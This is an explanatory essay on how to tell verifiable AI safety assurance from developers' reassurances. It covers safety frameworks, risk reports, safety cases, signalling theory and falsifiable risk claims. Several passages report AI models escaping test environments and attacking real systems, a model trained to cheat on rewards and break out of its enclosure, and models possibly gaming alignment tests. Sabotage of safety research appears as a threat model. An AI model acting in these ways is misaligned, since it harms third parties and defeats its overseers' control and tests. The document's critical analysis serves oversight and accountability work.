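# What separates a genuine AI safety assurance from a developer's reassuring statement

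## The documents in which developers say their models are safe

Companies that build the most capable AI models say a great deal about whether those models are safe, in everything from interviews and blog posts to reports of more than a hundred pages. They mostly conclude that the danger is low enough for them to carry on. How far a reader should believe them depends on the evidence and reasoning behind that conclusion, and on whether anyone outside the company can examine them.

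This section concerns frontier developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for organisations that design and train complete frontier systems, meaning general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models. The term covers a handful of private companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not the far larger number of firms that build products on other developers' models.

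Developers' safety documents deal mainly with catastrophic risk, though definitions of catastrophe vary. Buhl and colleagues mean harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the term for much worse harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

The nonprofit METR tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. The three dangers that appear most often in these policies are that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks (for instance on critical infrastructure), or speed up AI development by doing the work of expert AI researchers. Some companies add misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or uses methods that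 its developers and users would reject. This can happen without a malicious user. Anthropic's main worry about misalignment is sabotage, in which a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

Developers' documents cover different dangers. Anthropic's February 2026 report has separate sections for sabotage, automated research and two grades of chemical and biological weapons, but none for users who use a model for cyberattacks. According to METR's summary, the framework of the Canadian company Cohere covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. A low rating therefore applies only to the dangers on that company's list.

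### Why outsiders cannot simply test for themselves

Anyone with an account can try to make a released chatbot misbehave, but this tests only the finished product with its protections switched on. Much of the risk these documents describe arises earlier. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally for research, model training and security before releasing it. Some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

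That article's headline points to a second blind spot. Anthropic runs automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on its contractors' conversations. An outsider could have tested the public product every day during that time without discovering this. The public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in a report.

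Outsiders also cannot repeat a developer's checks on training without access to the training materials. For the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff examined the training data and the environments in which the model practised its tasks.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access that outsiders normally lack. It covered their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers), and private information about how each company used and monitored AI internally. Readers of the public report got less, because each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could print.

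Reviewers can see much more of the evidence than the public does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious reason, since faster AI development is one of the risks under assessment, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's word instead of the evidence.

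### The kinds of document

Developers write about safety in five main types of document, and outsiders respond to these in a sixth, the outside review. The table lists the developers' documents from least to most structured, followed by the outside review.

| Document | Author | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Executives, researchers or press staff | Any time | To tell the public how the company sees or handles risk |
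| System card, or model card | The developer | With the release of a model | To report that model's tests and safeguards |
| Safety framework | The developer | Before the models it covers, with later revisions | To set out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them |
| Risk report | The developer | Periodically | To argue how large the catastrophic risk from the company's models is |
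| Safety case | The developer, for a reviewer and a decision-maker | Before a major decision, such as a release | To argue that one system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting |
| Outside review | A third-party evaluator | Alongside or after the developer's document | To judge the developer's evidence and reasoning |

Some public statements are only a line in an email. By April 2025 Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone "pre-release testing" and that the missing document was "forthcoming". A week after Google first sent that statement, it still had not published the card. Other statements are much more detailed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 2026, describes the sealed-off computing environments, monitoring and blocking measures that the company uses at each stage from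 research to public release.

System cards use two common terms. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter on dangerous requests or security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers use other names for the document, and Meta calls the one for its model Muse Spark 1.1 an "evaluation report". Meta (2026) first rated the model without safeguards and found that it reached the company's "high risk" threshold in some domains. The team then added and tested safeguards, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in every domain, and gave that as the ground for release. A reader can follow the steps, but Meta made the judgement at each one. The underlying estimates can also be weak. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its estimates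 of harm from weapons scenarios as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, including those it has yet to build, whereas a system card covers only one. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. One way a model reaches "Critical" is by being able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the "High" level and while it is still developing one at the "Critical" level.

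In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company has rated Critical, in this case for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

A risk report is broader than either of these documents. It assesses how much danger remains, given what the models can do and the protections around them. Anthropic says its version goes further than a system card because it evaluates the safeguards along with the model, covers the whole company's activities, including models used only internally, and gives an overall rating for each category of risk. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months.

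Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the title *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because, they explained, calling it a "safety case" might imply that they had met a level of risk fixed in advance. They claimed only to describe the level of risk they saw. Unlike a safety case, a risk report can reach an alarming conclusion without having failed.

Safety cases come from older industries. Buhl and colleagues recount that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following product design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a firm could follow every rule without thinking hard about whether its own system was safe. In a safety case, the developer must argue from evidence that its system is safe, and a list of tests passed or good practices followed is not enough.

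Full safety cases for frontier AI remain mostly an aim. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, for the UK's AI Security Institute) says that nobody yet knows how to write full and correct safety cases for such systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still called the debate about them "nascent". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It treats the full safety case as an "aspirational north star".

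Outside reviews differ mostly in how much the reviewer got to see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out about two weeks later, and for that review Anthropic had also shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

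### From the first frameworks to the risk reports

These documents are recent. METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" on 26 September 2023, according to the dated list in METR's *Updates*. Anthropic had published the first such policy earlier that month. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document". Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024.

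That same month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in early 2025. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the frameworks, lists six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that METR did not count as frameworks for severe risk. Publication is no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

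On 28 October 2025 Anthropic published its first report on misalignment risk. Its policy had until then taken effect mainly against misuse by people, and the report was practice for an obligation that the policy would impose for more capable models. In the report, Bowman and colleagues focused on Claude Opus 4 and concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of its autonomous misaligned actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. They knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer. Two reviews came out with the report, one by a separate team inside Anthropic and the other METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both endorsed the overall assessment but raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence.

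In its first company-wide report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It also wrote reports on single models, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and the April update on Mythos Preview. The Next Web reported that in the second company-wide report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which a developer that only wanted to reassure readers would have had little reason to do.

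### Who publishes what now

By late 2026 Anthropic has the fullest set: a framework, system cards, and periodic risk reports, several of them with reviews by METR.

OpenAI has two frameworks. The main one is the Preparedness Framework, and in 2025 OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings under it with each frontier model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with Californian and European law. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it describes.

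Google DeepMind is on version 3.1 of its framework, dated April 2026, and publishes model cards accompanied by longer safety reports. Meta replaced its original framework the same month. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new Advanced AI Scaling Framework and a safety report on the model Muse Spark. Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Naver, G42, Cohere and Magic had frameworks as of December 2025, according to METR's count.

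Without their qualifications, many of these documents make a single claim: "our model poses very low risk of catastrophe." An executive could say this in an interview without any support for it. Anthropic's researchers wrote something close to it in 2025, after several rounds of revision with two review teams. The following sections test the claim against one requirement at a time, beginning with what a listener learns from hearing it.

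## Reassurance and assurance: what a statement tells the listener

A reassurance is a statement meant to lower concern that gives the listener no way to check it. An executive who says in an interview that a model "poses very low risk of catastrophe" is offering one. Assurance is justified confidence in a stated safety claim, based on evidence and argument that others can examine. The same sentence can contribute to assurance only if a sceptical reader can trace it to test results, a method and reasoning, and check them for errors.

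A reassurance may well be true even when the listener cannot check it. In August 2026 Anthropic told members of Congress that the safeguards on its released models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents", in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, replied that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. Anthropic later ran tests and found that the filters on its model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and that those in its coding product would have blocked two. The company's own tests therefore largely supported its statement, but Casar had no way of knowing whether it was true when he replied.

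An assurance can be mistaken. Anthropic audits its models before release and reports the results in system cards, which readers can examine and criticise. Those cards described milder forms of the behaviour behind the break-ins, but nothing in the audits pointed to anything so severe. Because the tests were explicit, Anthropic could identify what was missing. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets, and it has since added one.

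Sincerity depends on what the speaker believes, and trustworthiness on how the speaker behaves over time. Neither shows whether a particular claim has support. An honest spokesperson can unknowingly repeat a colleague's error, and a company with a poor record can publish one excellent test.

### Grades of assurance in auditing

Accountants distinguish two grades of assurance under the International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000, which governs assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements. For "reasonable" assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that a company's emissions report is free of material error. For "limited" assurance, the practitioner does less, often relying mainly on questions to management and checks that the figures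 look plausible, and concludes only that nothing has come to their attention that suggests a material error. Even reasonable assurance is not certain, because practitioners work from samples and can miss a careful fraud.

These grades describe the work behind a conclusion. A developer's "very low risk" comes with no such grade, so readers have to work out for themselves how much checking was behind it. When METR's reviewers judged the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report using only the company's internal version, their work was closer to limited assurance than to reasonable assurance. Another difference is that an accountant compares figures with criteria the client usually did not write, whereas frontier developers mostly write their own thresholds.

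### How far a statement should move a listener

Suppose that a listener thinks it 80% likely that a system is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after hearing a statement:

new odds = old odds × P(statement if safe) / P(statement if unsafe)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the listener is to hear the statement if the system is safe than if it is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the listener's belief unchanged. The table uses invented figures for a developer that almost always says its system is safe and for a test that unsafe systems usually fail.

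| What the listener learns | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the system is safe, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer says it is safe | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 81% |
| The developer does not say so | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 44% |
| The system passes the test | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 95% |
| The system fails the test | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 33% |

The statement barely changes the listener's confidence because the developer would probably have made it even if the system were dangerous. The developer could do so without lying, since it may not have discovered the danger, or its press office may send the same line with every release. Hearing the line in ten interviews adds almost no evidence because all ten have the same source. The absence of an expected statement is much stronger evidence, and should lower the listener's confidence that the system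 is safe from 80% to 44%.

In practice, the listener doesn't know these percentages. An admirer and a critic of a company can disagree about how readily it would have published the same statement about an unsafe model, and the statement gives them no way to settle it. With a test, researchers can at least investigate the question by building a model they know to be unsafe and checking whether the test catches it. Anthropic did something like this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post about its response to the break-ins. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated security tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its enclosure and attack other systems, and none of the publicly available models they tested in the same simulations misbehaved as much.

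According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks people would probably dismiss as deceptive an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". A cure would be hard to fake, but it would show that AI is useful without showing whether it is safe.

### When words can carry information

Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to send it, it binds nobody and it cannot be verified. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that listeners can still learn from such messages, but the most they can learn depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from theirs. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, the listener picks a response to match it, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between that response and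 the one it wanted.

Suppose a model's danger is measured from 0 to 1, and the developer wants the regulator's response to be 0.1 lower than the regulator would choose with full knowledge. The regulator cannot believe an exact figure, because the developer would understate it. The most the developer can credibly report is whether the danger is below or above 0.7. A regulator who hears "below" responds at 0.35, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" responds at 0.85. When the danger is exactly 0.7, the developer wants a response of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of the line. A report of "below" covers everything from harmless to fairly dangerous models. Once the gap between their preferred responses reaches 0.25, even this report stops being credible, and the developer's statement gives the regulator no information.

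Spoken estimates of AI risk can be vague. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) criticises Amodei's answer when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked him whether AI could kill all humans. By So8res's account, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". One listener might take that to mean one in a thousand, and another one in ten.

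In the model, the speaker knows the true danger and the listener knows how far their interests diverge. AI developers are often unsure of the danger, and much of the argument between their critics and defenders is about how far developers' interests diverge from the public's. The model also leaves out the harm that a false statement can do to the developer. A company that will make many more statements has a reputation to lose, and some false statements carry legal penalties.

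In his 1973 model of the job market, Michael Spence explained how an expensive act can inform people when words do not. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. In his example, they pay 2 to people they believe to be able and 1 to everyone else. Reaching a level of education *y* costs an able person *y*/2 and a less able person *y*. If employers require a level of 1.5 for the higher wage, able people study because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. Less able people don't, because it would cost them 1.5. Employers can then use the degree to tell the two groups apart, even if nobody learned anything useful. If the degree cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get one, and employers could learn nothing from it about ability.

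That condition is hard to meet for AI. A developer that holds back a model for four months loses about the same sales either way, so outsiders cannot infer from the delay whether the model is safe or dangerous. They may learn something about the developer's leaders, because leaders who care about safety get something they want in return for the lost revenue and are therefore more willing to delay than leaders who do not care.

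In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can verify whatever they disclose. Suppose five developers each have a different test result, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). If all stay silent, the public assumes each has the average, 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 do better by publishing. The average among the silent then falls to 2, which gives the developer with 3 a reason to publish, and after that the developer with 2. Only the worst result stays hidden, and the public can infer it.

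For this to work, the public must know that the results exist, publishing them must have no downside, and someone must be able to verify them. All three conditions are doubtful for frontier AI. A developer may never have run the test. If it has, the results may help competitors or weapon-makers, so safe and unsafe developers have the same respectable reason not to publish. Outsiders can seldom confirm that the results a developer does publish are genuine.

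Casar's letter shows how hard it is to interpret an incomplete answer. He complained that Anthropic had not fully said whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and he took this as a sign that it was not treating the matter seriously enough. But the company did not have a reliable answer. Its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, so even a sincere "yes" would have been false. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts while assembling material to share with METR.

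In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed ways to provide the verification that frontier AI lacks. The report examines how far AI developers can make verifiable claims about their systems and how far other parties can assess those claims. Its proposals include third-party audits, payments to outsiders who find safety flaws, shared records of AI incidents, software that leaves an audit trail, and more precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. It describes developers as "earning" trust when they provide evidence for their claims, and as "trustworthy" when they routinely provide enough of it.

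The report warns that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development, and that laws and their enforcement also matter greatly. If a developer decides which claims outsiders may check, it can pick the ones it expects to pass, leaving the public with solid evidence on minor questions and only an executive's word on major ones. There are also claims that no one can verify. An auditor can confirm that a filter was running on a given day, but no accepted test yet measures how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

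### Two companies' accounts of their incidents

Anthropic first disclosed the break-ins on 30 July 2026. It said it had told Claude there was no internet access, when a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. It gave a similar explanation in a letter to Congress, writing that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not point to "misaligned goals". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports this wording in a list of criticisms of the company and notes there that Anthropic later walked the letter back.

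The misconfiguration was real, but its likelihood ratio for misalignment is about 1, because a cautious model and a reckless one would both have found the internet connected. They would differ in what they did next.

Anthropic's July report also said that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude had regularly written this in its chain of thought. As with a company's press statement, the model might have written this whether or not it was true. Anthropic's researchers checked by rerunning the most serious case from points in the transcript and editing what the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

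In its post of 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it did not regard the incidents as "operational issues alone". In a fuller assessment that followed, it conceded that it should have avoided "making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It attributed the early claims to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, which explains why its judgement was preliminary better than it explains why it was confident. Anthropic now saw two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

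Read narrowly, the sentence in the letter may still be true. The assessment found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise they were given, so "misaligned goals" might be the wrong name for what went wrong. But most members of Congress would have taken the sentence to mean that the model was fine and the set-up was faulty.

The assessment gave readers much more information than the July account had. Anthropic published the transcript of the most serious case, described its methods and their limits, and signed an agreement giving METR access to further transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Outsiders can now dispute the company's reading of that case by citing specific lines in the transcript.

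That July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. CBS News reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company had "paused" its testing while it improved the isolation of its test environments. A listener could not tell from that remark which tests had stopped, how serious the problem was, or what OpenAI would require before restarting the tests.

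OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gave outsiders more information. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged in the report that an internal team had noticed the models' unauthorised communication as early as late May, but that nobody had escalated its significance. A company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have left that out, so the admission is more informative than the podcast remark. Casar also asked Anthropic to commit to a report of comparable depth.

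### What a costly act shows

In October the argument shifted from Anthropic's statements to its actions. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised the company's response to a backlash over a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Calvin listed nine reasons for distrust, and Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

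Four of Calvin's reasons concerned Anthropic's role in speeding up AI: a team designing the company's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of that power to automate AI research, and the company's own estimate that Claude now leads 26% of its AI development work. Two were changes to its safety policies. The others were the letter to Congress, the draft bill, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

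Amodei's list included support for California's safety law when regulation was unpopular, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He also cited the Mythos-class models. Anthropic had them in February but gave access only to a few partners in defensive cybersecurity until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were ready and it made the models generally available. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He treated the first four of Calvin's points as ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have done better on the letter, the comment and the bill.

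The two men were mostly arguing about what kind of company Anthropic is. None of Calvin's points is evidence that a particular model is dangerous, and most of Amodei's would be equally true if one were. Two of Amodei's examples, the strict filters against biological weapons and the company's long published reports, do bear on the models themselves. Their value as evidence depends on how well the filters work and what the reports contain, regardless of their cost. The filters, for instance, were off for contractors' conversations for eleven months.

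Even as evidence of motive, a company's sacrifice can have more than one explanation. Mowshowitz grants that the decisions hurt Anthropic considerably and does not see nefarious schemes behind them, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to act in several cases. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* finds the company's actions understandable on economic grounds and its safety justifications the unusual part. An embarrassing admission can also do a company less harm than it appears to. In Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, Jake Moore of the security firm ESET suggests that the publicity around OpenAI's Hugging Face incident made it easier for Anthropic to admit its break-ins.

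People also make sacrifices to raise an alarm. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years as a researcher there, alarmed at what he had seen. Giving up such a job is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it does not establish how dangerous the models are, just as delaying a release does not establish that they are safe.

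Motive still matters, because it affects how much weight the developer's later statements deserve. Suppose that costly acts have persuaded a listener that a developer is completely honest and never calls a model safe after finding it dangerous. Let *d* be the share of dangerous models that the developer detects, and assume it raises no false alarms. It will then call every safe model safe, along with the dangerous ones it has missed, so the likelihood ratio of its statement is 1/(1 − *d*). If it detects 30% of dangerous models, its statement raises a listener's confidence that a model is safe from 80% to 85%. If it detects 80%, that confidence rises to 95%. If it detects none, the listener's confidence should stay at 80%, even though the developer is completely honest.

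Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. A costly delay is some evidence of willingness, but an outsider can learn very little from it about whether the developers would notice a problem. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it learned of the break-ins only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records.

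## Falsifiable claims: what a safety statement must specify

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed this criterion in the 1930s to distinguish scientific theories from other statements. "Our model poses very low risk of catastrophe" does not meet it, because if a disaster happened, the developer could answer that an older version caused it, that a customer had switched off the safeguards, that the damage was not quite catastrophic, or that unlikely events sometimes happen. To rule out such answers, the developer has to specify in advance the system, the setting, the harm, the period, the level of risk and the observations that would count against the claim.

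### Rewriting the claim until it can fail

A safety claim must specify the system it covers, because a developer may run several versions of a model at once, and may change the filters, tools or standing instructions around a version without changing its name. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) specifies that the conclusion under review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. The conclusion therefore gives no information about the stronger Mythos Preview, which came out before METR finished the review. For an imaginary Model X, the claim might begin "Model X, version 3, with the filters and monitoring in place on 1 January 2027".

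A system that is safe in one setting can be dangerous in another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that people talk about the reliability of a program when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can crash often at one site and rarely at another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A model that answers customers' questions can cause harm in different ways from one that edits its developer's own code. The claim about Model X should therefore specify that it covers both customers and staff.

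A safety claim about catastrophe must specify how much harm counts as catastrophic and which causes it covers. Even professional readers can lose track of which harm a rating refers to. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described Anthropic's August misalignment rating as covering "smaller hazards", although that section of the report is about catastrophic harm. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the section excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. He objects that most of what went wrong in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental harm that models did while pursuing something else. Enormous damage by a careless model would not contradict a claim that covers only deliberate damage.

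Engineers express the period in several ways. Littlewood and Strigini suggest failures per hour for a system that runs continuously, failures per demand for an emergency shutdown system, and the chance of completing a mission for something like a flight. The choice can make a risk look large or small. One standard for civil aircraft allows a critical system one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which comes to about a 10% chance of at least one failure across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Developers run many copies of an AI model at once, so a claim should cover all of them over a stated period. The longest natural period is the company's lifetime, which *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* uses in its example of a strict standard, a total existential risk below 0.25%.

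A level of risk can also be absolute or marginal. Anthropic's report gives both, the whole risk from its models and the amount they add in a world where other developers have similar ones. A developer could truthfully call its marginal risk tiny because its competitors' models are just as dangerous. With an absolute figure, the claim about Model X now reads:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, the chance that Model X, version 3, with its current filters and monitoring, plays a decisive part in an event that causes more than 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage is below 1 in 10,000. This counts every copy, all use by customers and staff, and accidents as well as deliberate acts.

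This is much better, but no outcome would strictly refute it, since a catastrophe might be the unlucky one in 10,000. Popper recognised this problem with probability statements and proposed that scientists agree beforehand to treat sufficiently improbable outcomes as refutations. Suppose a critic puts the risk from Model X at 1 in 100. A catastrophe would be 100 times as likely on the critic's figure as on the developer's, so it would be strong evidence for the critic, but it would come too late to help. Six months without a catastrophe would be only 1.01 times as likely on the developer's figure as on the critic's.

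The developer must therefore name observations that could come earlier. It might promise to withdraw the claim if Model X completes any task on a published list without help, or if its monitoring misses more than 1 in 20 planted acts of sabotage. In August Anthropic described one such observation for automated research. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying the risk may become a concern at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic judged that it had not reached that point. An outsider can dispute that judgement, though both sides would need to agree on how to measure progress and which earlier years to compare it with.

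Most test results come without a stated threshold for which scores would be worrying, so no score can count against the safety claim. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe.

### What "very low" means to different readers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, later recalled that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, while an official at the State Department had taken it to mean much lower odds. When Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

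Defining a probability phrase helps readers less than printing the numbers beside it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to put numbers on such phrases in sentences from the panel's reports. The answers varied widely and tended towards 50%, even when the volunteers had the panel's definitions in front of them. The answers also varied with the volunteers' politics and views on climate change. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the phrase, the answers moved closer to each other and to the official meaning.

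Institutions also define probability terms differently. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for probabilities between 5% and 20%, which is mostly above the IPCC's range. METR has suggested using the same term for anything below 1%. In its summary of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the overall risk "Very low but not negligible" without giving a figure, so a reader could apply any of these scales.

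The evidence for a safety claim can also be worded vaguely. Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was "very low" relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

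Readers also can't calculate an overall risk from verbal probabilities. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's August report breaks down the risk from each form of misalignment into the probability that it exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. Anthropic calls unnoticed misalignment across a broad range of situations "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these to mean 10% and 60%, which leaves a 4% chance of misalignment that the safeguards do not stop. Another might take them to mean 1% and 80%, which leaves 0.2%. The first estimate is 20 times the second, even before accounting for the size of the harm.

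A change of rating is just as hard to interpret. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, it attributed the change to the recent security incidents, according to SiliconANGLE. Mowshowitz says the report's numbered claims still supported "very low", but the company chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Both accounts can be right, but a reader can't tell whether Anthropic's estimate rose tenfold or barely moved. The overall rating also could not have been lower than "low", because, as Mowshowitz noticed, the report gives that rating to one component, deliberately engineered misalignment.

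When nobody knows how to measure a risk, a developer could print a range, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, which would show readers how little it knows. There is also a respectable case for leaving numbers out. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some engineers they respect oppose probabilities for design faults altogether, because they think nobody can establish such figures and see them as "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". A developer that printed "0.013%" for such a risk would deserve that criticism.

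Littlewood and Strigini recommend stating a level of risk together with the confidence that it holds, for instance 90% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. One benefit, in their view, is that this can show how little reason there is to be confident in a system before anyone uses it. In August, Anthropic could have given both figures to show whether it had raised its risk estimate, lowered its confidence, or both.

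### Cotra's case for putting evidence first

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks that talk of verifying developers' claims puts the cart before the horse. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues from these premises about the risk that people lose control of AI:

1. The science is at an early stage. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to game them. Even a forecast a few months ahead is shaky, because AI that improves itself could suddenly become far more capable.
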